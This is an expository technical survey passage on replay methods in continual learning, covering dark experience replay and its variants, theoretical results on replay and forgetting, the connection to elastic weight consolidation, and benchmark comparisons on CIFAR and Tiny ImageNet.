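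$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\mathrm{softmax}(h/\tau)_i - \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)_i\right] \approx \frac{1}{K\tau^2}\left[(h_i-\bar h)-(z_i-\bar z)\right],$$

because $e^u \approx 1+u$ for small $u$. If the average logits $\bar h$ and $\bar z$ are equal, this is proportional to $h_i - z_i$, and so is the gradient of the squared distance.

DER doesn't use a high temperature, so the two losses behave differently. Logits of −8 and −12 for an unlikely class both give a probability close to zero, so the gap between them barely affects the KL divergence. It adds 16 to the squared distance, as any gap of 4 would. Buzzega and colleagues chose logits to avoid losing this information in the softmax. The squared distance also penalizes changes in the overall level of the logits. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) have a KL divergence of zero but a squared distance of 300.

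The DER loss is

$$L_{\text{DER}} = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2\big],$$

and DER++ adds the ordinary loss $\ell$ on the labels $y$ of stored examples:

$$L_{\text{DER++}} = L_{\text{DER}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Buzzega and colleagues report stable performance with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.5, and *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) still uses those values for its DER++ baseline. However, the effect of $\alpha$ depends on the implementation. Some implementations, including the one in *What Must Replay Preserve?* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), divide the squared distance by the number of classes. With 100 classes, this makes the matching term a hundred times weaker for the same $\alpha$.

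### The algorithm

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw stored examples with their logits from the buffer. For DER++, make a second, independent draw for the label loss.
2. For photographs, apply random crops and flips to the new and stored images.
3. Compute the network's logits for the new images and keep a copy.
4. Compute the loss $L$ and take one descent step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
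5. Offer each new example to the buffer by reservoir sampling. If the buffer accepts it, store the original image with the logits from step 3. DER++ stores the label too.

The published pseudocode prints a plus sign in step 4, which would increase the loss.

Training on the new batch already requires the logits in step 3, so recording them takes no extra pass through the network. They also take little space. A CIFAR-10 image occupies 3,072 bytes, and its ten logits add 40 bytes at 32-bit precision. Logits over a language model's whole vocabulary would add far more.

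Random cropping and flipping change the image each time, so the stored logits belong to one version and the network later has to reproduce them for another. As a side effect, DER trains the network to give similar outputs for slightly different views of the same image.

### A worked example

Suppose a stored example has logits (2, 1, −1), and class 1 is correct. After training on new data, the network gives it logits (0.5, 1, 1). The table shows the gradient of three possible losses with respect to the current logits. Gradient descent raises a logit if its gradient is negative and lowers it if the gradient is positive.

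| Loss on the stored example | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the correct label (ER) | −0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| KL divergence from the stored probabilities | −0.47 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Squared logit distance (DER) | −3 | 0 | 4 |

The cross-entropy gradient is the current probabilities, (0.23, 0.38, 0.38), minus 1 for the correct class. ER therefore lowers the logits of classes 2 and 3 equally, since both classes are wrong and have the same logit. The DER gradient is twice the difference between current and stored logits. DER therefore leaves class 2's logit unchanged, because it still matches its stored value, and lowers class 3's, which has risen by 2. Over time DER restores the old ranking, in which class 2 was the more likely mistake. The effect of the KL divergence is between those of ER and DER. It lowers class 2's logit slightly, even though that logit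 already matches its stored value, because class 2's probability also depends on the other two logits.

Once the network's logits return to (2, 1, −1), the DER gradient is zero. The cross-entropy gradient there is still (−0.29, 0.26, 0.04). Because cross-entropy never reaches zero, ER keeps widening the gap between the correct class and the rest for as long as it replays the example.

Buzzega and colleagues also conjecture that DER++ can recover some information about a class with no examples in the buffer, because the logits stored with examples of other classes include scores for that class.

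### Targets from the middle of training

Reservoir sampling can accept an example at any point in a task, so many stored logits come from a network that has only partly learned it. Buzzega and colleagues acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive, but they found no loss of performance. They compare the buffer to many teachers, since it contains outputs from many versions of the network, whereas iCaRL has a single teacher at a time.

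DER can still store poor targets because it may record a network's logits for an example before the network has learned that example's class. Suppose a network has learned cats and dogs and then starts training on trucks. It might give the first truck logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and −3 for truck. If that truck enters the buffer, DER trains the network to classify it as a cat for as long as the example stays there. DER doesn't store labels, so nothing in the buffer shows that the target is wrong.

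DER++ counters this with its label term, which raises the truck score and lowers the others. The correction has a limit, though. Write $p$ for the current probabilities and $y$ for a vector with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the two buffer terms alone determined the output for this example, and $\alpha = \beta$, their gradients would cancel at

$$h = z + \tfrac{1}{2}(y-p).$$

No entry of $y-p$ is larger than 1, so the label can raise the truck score from −3 to at most −2.5. If the loss for a ten-class network divides the squared distance by ten, the fraction becomes 5 and the score could rise to nearly 2. The label term therefore only partly corrects a bad target, by an amount that depends on the loss weights, and the network has to learn the rest of the correction from other truck examples.

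Another response is to store logits at better moments. Jeeveswaran, Arani and Zonooz (2024), in *Gradual Divergence for Seamless Adaptation*, argue that logits from the very beginning or end of a task are poor targets, and that those from the middle reveal most about similarities between classes. Their sampling rule follows a bell curve centred on the middle of each task. This requires knowing where each task begins and ends, which gives up DER's main practical advantage. They credit the rule for their method's higher accuracy than DER++ on the first task, but the method also trains a second classifier with a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

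### Updating old targets with X-DER

*Class-Incremental Continual Learning into the eXtended DER-verse* (Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that includes DER's creators, identifies two further weaknesses. One concerns classes that appear after an example enters the buffer. DER's output layer has a score for every class from the start. If the buffer stores an image of a tiger during the first task, the stored logits include a score for leopards, although the network has never seen one. When leopards arrive in the fifth task, DER still trains the network to give the tiger its old leopard score, which doesn't reflect that tigers and leopards look alike.

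Their extension, X-DER, updates these scores. When it replays an old example during a new task, it overwrites the stored logit $z_k$ of each class $k$ in that task with a scaled version of the current logit $h_k$:

$$z_k \leftarrow h_k\cdot\min\left(\gamma\,\frac{z_y}{h_{\max}},\ 1\right).$$

Here $z_y$ is the stored score of the correct class, $h_{\max}$ is the highest current score among the new task's classes, and $\gamma$ is usually 0.75. The scaling is needed because a network partway through a new task tends to score the new classes too high. If the correct class has a stored score of 8 and two new classes currently score 10 and 5, the factor is 0.6 and the buffer stores 6 and 3. The scores of classes the network had already learned at storage don't change. iCaRL also adds new classes to its teacher by replacing the teacher after each task, but each replacement has already forgotten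 some of the old classes.

The other weakness is a bias towards the newest task. When DER misclassifies older images, it mostly assigns them to the newest task's classes. Ordinary cross-entropy on new examples lowers the scores of every other class, so X-DER computes it over the new task's classes only. It also adds a penalty if the highest score among old or future classes comes within 0.3 of the correct class's score. Finally, X-DER trains the outputs reserved for future classes to respond similarly to images of the same class, so that their scores aren't strongly negative when their own task begins.

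The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. Joint training reached 70.4 percent.

| Method | 500 stored images (%) | 2,000 stored images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 22.1 | 38.6 |
| DER++ | 38.3 | 53.6 |
| X-DER without updates to stored logits | 42.7 | 56.6 |
| X-DER | 49.9 | 59.1 |

With 500 images, X-DER gains 11.7 points over DER++, but removing the updates reduces that gain by 7.3 points. With 2,000 images, the updates add only 2.6 points.

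Deng and colleagues tested what the outdated scores contribute by training DER++ on the same ten tasks with 500 stored images. When they stopped matching the scores of later classes, accuracy fell from 37.6 to 22.5 percent. But replacing all of those scores with the constant −2 changed accuracy by less than half a point. The individual values evidently carry almost no information, and matching them helps because it keeps the scores of newer classes low on old images. Adding a suitable constant to the last task's logits after training has much the same effect. In a separate set of runs, dropping the matching lowered accuracy by 14.9 points without this correction and by 1.8 points with it.

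Scores for classes the network already knew when the scores were stored behave differently. Deng and colleagues moved each wrong class's score to another class from the same task, which kept the values but scrambled the information about which classes are similar. This lowered accuracy by 4.3 points before the correction and 4.0 after it. X-DER's updated scores also contain information about similarity. Replacing the scores it writes for the current task with their average lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 43.2 percent, about the same as not writing them at all.

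These results suggest that DER outperforms ER because it is less biased towards new classes and represents more accurately how old classes resemble each other. In 32 paired runs, DER++ led ER by 15.2 points as trained and by 5.7 points after the correction for bias. A method could therefore capture much of the benefit by reducing the bias alone.

### Correcting bias with DLER

Dual-logit experience replay (DLER), from Lin, Feng and Lee (2026), in *DLER*, takes that approach. Despite its name, it stores no past outputs. Its two kinds of logits are two ways of scoring an image with the current network. If $\varphi$ is the image's feature vector and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias for class $i$, the ordinary logit is

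$$w_i^\top\varphi + b_i = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert\varphi\rVert\cos(w_i,\varphi) + b_i .$$

The cosine logit keeps only $\cos(w_i,\varphi)$, multiplied by a constant. Lin and colleagues found that the angle between the vectors adapts quickly to new classes but is prone to bias, while the vectors' lengths help preserve old classes. DLER therefore trains on new examples with cosine logits only. It uses a weighted mixture of the two losses on replayed examples, and ordinary logits at test time.

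Suppose an image of an old class has a feature vector of length 1, and the biases are zero. The cosine between its feature vector and the class weight vector is 0.6 for the correct class and 0.8 for a new class, so cosine logits wrongly favor the new class. If replay has made the old class's weight vector 2 units long and the new class's is 1 unit long, the ordinary logits are 1.2 and 0.8, which correctly favor the old class.

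DLER adds a loss that pulls features of the same class together, so that a correction learned on a few stored images carries over to others. It also divides the buffer equally among classes and favours images for which the ordinary logits give the correct class a higher probability than the cosine logits do.

Lin and colleagues tested DLER in a single pass over the data, on three image datasets with four buffer sizes each. It had the highest average accuracy in all 12 cases. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images, it reached 25.1 percent, against 17.6 for ER and 17.2 for DER++. The two kinds of logits contributed most. With 400 stored images on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they raised accuracy from 5.2 to 9.7 percent, and the other additions raised it to 11.9.

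DER++ did about as well as ER in these tests, but it led by 15 points when Deng and colleagues trained for 50 passes over each task. One possible reason is that in a single pass, DER++ stores the network's output for each example before the network has trained on it, so the stored outputs contain little worth preserving.

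## What theory says about replay

A replay method no longer has most of the old data, so it minimises an estimate of the joint training loss. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, compare the two for a sequence of $T$ tasks, with $m$ stored examples from each old task and $n$ examples of the new one:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

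$$\hat J(\theta)=\sum_{t<T}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{M}_t}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_T}\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

Here $D_t$ is the distribution of task $t$, $\mathcal{M}_t$ holds its stored examples, and $S_T$ is the new training set.

For weights chosen without looking at the buffer, the estimate is correct on average, and its error shrinks with $\sqrt{m}$. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across a task's examples, an average over 100 of them is typically off by about 0.1. But training selects weights that do well on the stored examples, so the buffer loss ends up too low. Gong and colleagues bound the expected gap between $J$ and $\hat J$ by

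$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}\,I(S;W)},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{(T-1)/m+1/n}.$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how widely the loss varies. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures how much information the final weights contain about the particular training examples. $N_{\text{eff}}$ acts as an effective sample size. For ten CIFAR-100 tasks with 5,000 images each and a buffer of 500 images shared among the nine old tasks, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 6, compared with 500 if the buffer held all the old images. The bound is therefore nine times looser for the same mutual information. More new data barely helps, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $m/(T-1)$. The bound is only an upper limit, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

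### Fitting the buffer instead of the old data

Chaudhry and colleagues found that a network can memorise a tiny buffer and still benefit from it. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) offer an explanation in *Rehearsal revealed*. They trained image classifiers with replay and measured the old task's loss along the straight line from the weights before the new task to the weights after it. The loss rose steadily, with no peak in between, so replay had kept the network in or at the edge of the same low-loss region, which is why it works. However, the new task pulls the weights towards the edge of this region, where the old task's loss climbs steeply and the buffer approximates it poorly. The weights can stop at a point where the loss is low on the stored examples but already high on other old ones.

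Taking repeated steps on each new batch makes overfitting to the buffer worse. In *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal*, Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2022) took ten gradient steps per batch, drawing different stored examples each time. The old task's loss ended at 2.1 on the buffer but 7.9 on test images, worse than the 4.6 expected from guessing uniformly among the dataset's 100 classes. Within a few steps, the loss on the new batch was 10 to 100 times lower than the loss on the stored examples. The new data then had little regularising effect, and the network was trained almost as if on the buffer alone. Randomly altering the images at each step counteracted the overfitting, and combining this with repeated steps raised accuracy over plain ER by 9 to 17 percent on four benchmarks.

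### Weighting the past and the future

ER usually gives the new batch and the replayed batch equal weight. Joint training on ten tasks of equal size would give the nine old ones 90 percent of the weight, whereas ER gives them 50 percent at the start of the tenth. With reservoir sampling the share then falls, because new examples replace old ones in the buffer. Zhang and colleagues derive the weight of the old tasks relative to the new one as

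$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+2N_{\text{cur}}/N_{\text{past}}},$$

where $N_{\text{cur}}$ and $N_{\text{past}}$ count the examples seen so far from the current task and from all earlier ones. By the end of the tenth task, $\beta$ is 0.82 and the old tasks' share is 45 percent.

Giving the buffer more weight would bring the estimate closer to the joint loss, but it would also make the network fit the same few examples more closely. Zhang and colleagues link the risk of overfitting to the size of a new task relative to the buffer. With a 2,000-slot buffer, overfitting was severe on a dataset whose tasks were six times the size of the buffer, and milder on one whose tasks were about the same size as the buffer.

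Even the exact joint loss may be the wrong objective. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) point out that the goal is to perform well on future data, whose distribution is generally unknowable. It may resemble the past, the current task, or neither. If the stream is stable, a buffer sampled uniformly from it eventually matches the future distribution, but after a lasting change the buffer gives too much weight to data that will not return.

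### The perfect-memory result

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) ask how much an algorithm would have to remember to avoid forgetting altogether. Under their very general definition, an algorithm carries its weights and any additional information, such as a buffer, from task to task. A pass-or-fail criterion, such as an average loss below some threshold, determines which weights are acceptable for each task. The algorithm is optimal if, after every task, its weights are acceptable for all tasks so far.

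The two-weight network shows why this requires so much memory. The old example has input (1, 1) and correct output 1, so every point on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ solves the old task. The new task in the earlier example requires the point (1, 0), but another task might have required any other point on the line, such as (0.2, 0.8). An algorithm that kept only its current weights, (0.5, 0.5), could not determine which other points solve the old task. To be ready for any next task, it has to retain the whole line. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory, which means being able to reconstruct every solution that is still acceptable, apart from differences that no possible task could reveal.

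Strictly, this is a memory of solutions rather than data, but stored data can encode those solutions. One example is enough to define the line, and a linear model with $d$ weights never needs more than $d$ examples. The set of acceptable weights for a deep network is far more complicated, and a small buffer can only approximate it.

The proof depends on how freely tasks can vary. Its simplest version assumes that for any weights, some possible task can be solved only by those weights or equivalent ones. A more general version assumes that some sequence of tasks can narrow the solutions to one set of weights and its equivalents, and adds technical conditions on what the algorithm retains. Both are worst-case results and apply only to sequences that a single set of weights can solve. If later tasks resemble earlier ones, or if occasional failures are acceptable, an algorithm may need much less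 memory.

Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the result explains why replay does better in benchmarks than penalties on weight changes. A buffer approximates the old data, whereas a penalty relies on a strong assumption about where the acceptable sets overlap. The argument is reasonable, but the theorem concerns perfect memory and does not establish how fast performance falls as memory shrinks.

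They also argue that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. One of their examples is a linear model that must keep every prediction error below a limit. This example supports the claim less than it appears to, because when the old data is stored, finding weights that meet the limit is a linear programme, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

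Replaying all past data doesn't always prevent forgetting. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analyse a network with one hidden layer that trains on task 1, then on tasks 1 and 2 together, and so on. Each input contains a signal that identifies its class and a patch of random noise. They prove that, despite full replay, the network can learn a task and later fall to nearly chance accuracy on it if the noise it memorises from later tasks outweighs the earlier task's signal. Under other conditions, related later tasks strengthen the signal enough for the network to learn a task it had initially failed to learn. Their results support training on tasks with strong signals first.

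### When replay increases forgetting

Replaying a few examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none, even when the data has no noise and a single set of weights can solve every task. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* for linear models with more weights than any one task can determine. When such a model trains on a task, gradient descent moves its weights to the nearest values that fit the task's examples.

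Suppose a model has three weights, all starting at zero, and the correct weights are (1, 1, 1). The first task has two examples, $x_1=(1,0,0)$ and $x_2=(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, and the second has one, $x_3=(0,0,1)$. After the first task the weights are (1, 0.6, 1.2), which fit $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. The output for $x_3$ is 1.2 instead of 1.

| Training on the second task | Final weights | Error on $x_1$ | Error on $x_2$ | Sum of squared errors |
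|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ alone | (1, 0.6, 1) | 0 | −0.13 | 0.018 |
| $x_3$ with $x_2$ replayed | (1.16, 0.68, 1) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.026 |

Without replay, only the third weight changes, which leaves the prediction for the old example $x_1$ unchanged and causes a small error on the other old example, $x_2$. Replaying $x_2$ removes that error by raising the first two weights. The prediction for $x_1$ depends only on the first weight, so raising that weight causes an error on $x_1$ that is larger than the one replay removed from $x_2$.

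The damage grows if $x_1$ appears in many tasks. Suppose $x_1$ appears in ten earlier tasks and $x_2$ appears only in the last of those ten. Average forgetting per earlier task is then 0.0018 without replay and 0.026 with it. As the number of tasks increases, this average approaches zero without replay but stays constant with it.

An adversary could pick these examples, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also show that replay can do harm when both the tasks' examples and the replayed ones are random. The reason lies in an angle. After the first task, the remaining error in the weights points in a direction that its examples cannot detect. Let $\theta$ be the angle between this direction and the space of directions that the second round of training cannot detect. In the two-task constructions, where the first task leaves only one such direction, expected forgetting on fresh examples of that task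 is proportional to

$$\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta.$$

At a small angle, the second round barely changes the error, so the error still goes undetected on the first task. At an angle near 90 degrees, the second round removes almost all of the error. Forgetting is worst at 45 degrees. Replay adds examples to the second round, which leaves fewer directions in which errors go undetected, so it can widen the angle but never narrow it. Widening the angle from 10 to 20 degrees multiplies forgetting by about 3.5, while widening it from 60 to 80 degrees reduces forgetting by more than 80 percent. In the three-weight example, replay widened the angle from 27 to 37 degrees.

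In one of their constructions, the angle starts at about 7 degrees, and replaying one random example raises expected forgetting by at least 40 percent. Forgetting without replay is small at that angle, so the absolute increase may be small too.

The effect disappears in several cases. If the second task causes no forgetting, the stored examples have no error and replaying them changes nothing. If the buffer holds enough examples to determine the first task completely, as storing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would in the three-weight case, replay eliminates forgetting. If every angle between the two tasks' undetected directions is at least 45 degrees, replay never increases forgetting on average over random correct weights.

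In small nonlinear networks trained on tasks built in the same way, forgetting also rose at first with the number of replayed examples and then fell. The same happened when a network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s. Replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay began to help only with four or more. When the network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay helped at every buffer size. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suggest that replay increased forgetting in the first case because 0 and 6 look alike, which makes the boundary between them sensitive to which examples the buffer holds.

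### From matching outputs to penalising weight changes

DER and distillation penalise changes in a network's outputs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and co-authors introduced in 2017, penalises changes in its weights. For small changes, the two approaches are nearly the same.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights after the old task and $\Delta$ the change since then. For an old input $x$, the KL divergence between the old and the current output probabilities is

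$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\hat\theta}\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta+\Delta})=-\sum_y p_{\hat\theta}(y|x)\big[\log p_{\hat\theta+\Delta}(y|x)-\log p_{\hat\theta}(y|x)\big].$$

Expand the bracket to second order in $\Delta$. The first-order term averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_y p_{\hat\theta}\,\nabla\log p_{\hat\theta}=\nabla\sum_y p_{\hat\theta}=0.$$

The second-order term contains the average of $-\nabla^2\log p_{\hat\theta}$. This equals the Fisher information matrix,

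$$F=\sum_y p_{\hat\theta}(y|x)\,\nabla\log p_{\hat\theta}(y|x)\,\nabla\log p_{\hat\theta}(y|x)^\top,$$

which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight and each pair of weights. So

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta.$$

EWC averages $F$ over the old data and keeps only its diagonal, one importance value per weight. As *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives it, the loss is

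$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2 .$$

Riemer and colleagues use the same expansion to explain why a KL penalty limits forgetting in fine-tuned language models. DER's squared logit distance also becomes a quadratic penalty for small weight changes $\Delta$, but with a different matrix. The penalty is $\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights.

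Keeping only the diagonal ignores the way changes to different weights can offset each other. In the two-weight network, raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount doesn't affect the old output, but the diagonal penalty penalizes each change separately. With $\lambda=1$, EWC ends at (0.75, 0.5), where the old output is 1.25 and the new one is 0.75, though both should be 1. Unlike replay, EWC cannot solve both tasks at any value of $\lambda$, because nothing in its loss moves $w_2$ from 0.5.

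The quadratic form also becomes less accurate as the weights move. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) describes the penalty as a local approximation of the old task's loss. EWC computes the importance values at the end of the old task and, as van de Ven and Tolias explain, ties them to the weights at that point. For example, a classifier with two classes and one weight might have a logit of 6 for an old example. It then gives the correct class a probability of 99.8 percent, and the Fisher information is only 0.0025. If the logit drops to 5.5, the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is 0.00031 and the true value is 0.00037. If it drops to 0, each class has a probability of 50 percent, and the estimate is 0.04 while the true value is 0.68. The penalty for a large change is smaller when the network was more confident.

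Replay avoids this error because it runs the current network on the stored examples at every step, which gives their actual loss or outputs however far the weights have moved. But replay measures only the stored examples, while EWC computes its importance values from all the old data.

### Networks that start from pretraining

None of these results describes how a deep network behaves when it starts from broad pretraining. The linear models start with all weights at zero, and Ding and colleagues' network starts with random weights. Knoblauch and colleagues' definitions cover any network, but their worst case allows the next task to be almost anything. A pretrained language model already predicts much of a new dataset well, because the new text shares vocabulary, grammar and facts with the old. Forgetting can be small in a linear model when tasks are closely related, but that is also when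 replaying a few examples can do harm. The theory doesn't show which effect matters more after pretraining, or how much a larger model's capacity helps, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) studies experimentally.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to fine-tuning. It treats the model as a mixture of an old and a new behaviour and analyses how much of the old one remains. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, so the data determine the optimal mixture. If the data contain only the new behaviour, the optimal share of the old one is zero, even though the model could represent both. Adding old samples to the training data changes that optimum, but mixing the old behaviour into the model's side of the objective does not. The analysis concerns the optimum with unlimited data, which a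 short fine-tuning run may stop long before reaching.

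## Experiments on image classification

Most of the evidence for dark experience replay comes from small image classifiers that start from random weights. Buzzega and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2020, ran the main experiments. Other researchers have since questioned whether the benchmarks used in this work measure continual learning, and whether limiting storage makes sense when computation costs far more.

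### The 2020 results

For their harder tests, Buzzega and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from scratch. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, with 50 passes over each task, and Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes each, with 100 passes. They tuned each method on a tenth of the training data, held back for validation, and averaged results over ten runs with different starting weights. The buffers held 200, 500 or 5,120 images.

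The table shows final accuracy in class-incremental learning, in percent. With no measure against forgetting, the network scored 19.6 on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on Tiny ImageNet. Joint training reached 92.2 and 60.0.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | 500 | 5,120 | Tiny ImageNet, 200 stored | 500 | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| FDR | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.7 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 29.0 |
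| iCaRL | 49.0 | 47.6 | 55.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| ER | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 27.4 |
| DER | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 11.9 | 17.8 | 36.7 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 19.4 | 39.0 |

With 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, DER is 17 percentage points more accurate than ER, and DER++ is 20 points more accurate than ER. Both differences are far larger than the variation between runs. With 5,120 stored images, about a tenth of the training set, they shrink to 1.3 and 2.8 points. On Tiny ImageNet, every method is far less accurate than joint training, and DER++'s lead over ER grows from 2.5 to 11.6 points as the buffer gets larger.

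The number of stored images per class may explain both patterns. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so its smallest buffer averages about one image per class and misses many classes, which leaves both methods little to replay. CIFAR-10's largest buffer holds about 512 images per class, and labels alone do nearly as well as labels and logits together. DER++ gains most between these extremes.

The results depend as much on the setting as on the buffer size. In task-incremental learning on CIFAR-10, where the network only has to choose between two classes, the three replay methods scored within a point of each other with a buffer of 200 images. With 5,120 images, ER was slightly ahead, at 97.0 percent against 95.4 for DER and 96.1 for DER++. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that much of DER's advantage comes from reducing the bias towards new classes, since that bias does little harm when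 the network never compares classes from different tasks.

In the domain-incremental experiments, every task contains all ten digits, so bias towards new classes cannot explain the results. With 200 stored images, ER scored 72.4 percent, DER 81.7 and DER++ 83.6 on 20 tasks, each with the digits' pixels shuffled differently. Buzzega and colleagues suggest that the stored logits help here because shuffling preserves the similarities between digits. For example, a 2 still resembles a 3 when the same shuffle applies to both.

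### Many passes or one

NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Buzzega and colleagues noticed that making 50 passes over a task requires knowing when the task ends, even though DER's main claimed advantage is that it doesn't require task boundaries. One reviewer asked for tests with a single pass.

The published paper's supplement includes a single-pass test. With 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, DER++ scored 41.9 percent and ER 37.6, a lead of about 4 points, compared with 20 when training made multiple passes. On Tiny ImageNet the two were within half a point at every buffer size. Buzzega and colleagues consider the single-pass test uninformative because even joint training reaches only 56.7 percent on CIFAR-10 in one pass, so low scores may reflect too little learning as much as forgetting. The objection is fair, but it also means that DER++'s large leads come from repeated passes over the data,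 which a real stream would not allow.

"Dark Experience for General Continual Learning" also introduces MNIST-360, a test for streams without clear task boundaries. The network sees two consecutive digits at a time, such as 0 and 1, while the images gradually rotate. The next digit then replaces the lower one. The stream omits 9, which looks like a rotated 6, and goes through the nine pairs three times without repeating an image. With the smallest of three buffers, ER scored 49.3 percent, DER 55.2 and DER++ 54.2. With the largest, all three scored between 75 and 76 percent, compared with 83.0 for joint training and 19.1 for training with no protection against forgetting. DER therefore works without task boundaries, but its lead over ER on this test is modest and the images are simple.

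Another reviewer could not match the reported iCaRL accuracy to the original iCaRL paper and asked for both figures side by side. Across the field, a baseline's accuracy can vary between papers by as much as the methods within a single paper differ from each other. For example, in single-pass training on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, this paper reports 37.6 percent for ER, while *GDumb*, by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, reports 27.5 percent.

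### Possible reasons for DER's advantage

Buzzega and colleagues also looked for properties of the trained networks that might explain the results, such as flat minima. Forgetting is smaller where the loss on old tasks has low curvature. They added random noise of increasing strength to the final weights and measured the loss on all the training images. The loss rose more for ER and FDR than for DER and DER++. A second measure of flatness, the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, was also lowest for DER and DER++.

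The second measure is hard to interpret. The sum, as computed in the paper, equals the average squared length of the gradient over the training images, and that gradient is large for images the network gets badly wrong. A network that has forgotten more will therefore score worse even if its minimum is no sharper. The noise test is less affected by this problem, but neither test shows that flatness reduced the forgetting.

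"Dark Experience for General Continual Learning" also tested calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated network is 80 percent confident, it is right about 80 percent of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, DER and DER++ had lower calibration error than ER and FDR and were less overconfident, probably because only ER keeps raising the correct class's score on examples the network already classifies correctly.

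The last experiment used only the buffers from the trained networks. A network trained from scratch on DER's buffer classified test images more accurately than one trained on the buffer from ER or FDR, especially when the buffers were small. ER and DER both store a random sample of images, so the difference between them presumably comes from DER's logits, which contain information from a network that saw the whole stream.

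### Training on the buffer alone

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania used this kind of training to challenge the field. Their method, GDumb (greedy sampler and dumb learner), only stores images in a buffer while the data arrive. When it needs space, it deletes a random image from the largest class, which keeps the classes balanced. When it has to make predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on only the images left in the buffer.

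GDumb beat replay methods in the single-pass setting they were designed for. The table shows percent accuracy on class-incremental CIFAR-10. MIR replays the examples whose loss a training step would increase most.

| Stored images | ER | MIR | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| 500 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 61.3 |

The comparison favours GDumb because it can make many passes over its stored images and trains on images spliced together from two others, which reduces overfitting. But the competing methods trained on the whole stream as well as the buffer and still did worse. Giving MIR five training steps per batch raised its score with a 1,000-image buffer to only 49.3.

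GDumb did not outperform other methods in every setting. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images and the other methods allowed repeated passes over each task, GDumb's final accuracy was 24.1 percent, compared with 42.9 for iCaRL and 46.9 for BiC, which corrects the bias towards new classes. GDumb outperformed both when the network started with 50 classes and learned the other 50 one at a time, averaging 58.4 percent over the sequence, compared with 44.2 for iCaRL and 47.1 for BiC. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that methods such as BiC work well with fewer, larger tasks and get worse over many small ones.

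The GDumb paper did not test DER. On CIFAR-10, GDumb scored 35.0 percent with 200 stored images and 45.8 percent with 500. With 50 passes per task, Buzzega and colleagues report 44.8 and 57.7 percent for ER and 64.9 and 72.7 percent for DER++. The training details differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but their size suggests that both methods retain much that the stored images and labels alone do not provide. With a single pass, ER scored 37.6 and 45.2 percent, so its advantage over GDumb nearly disappears.

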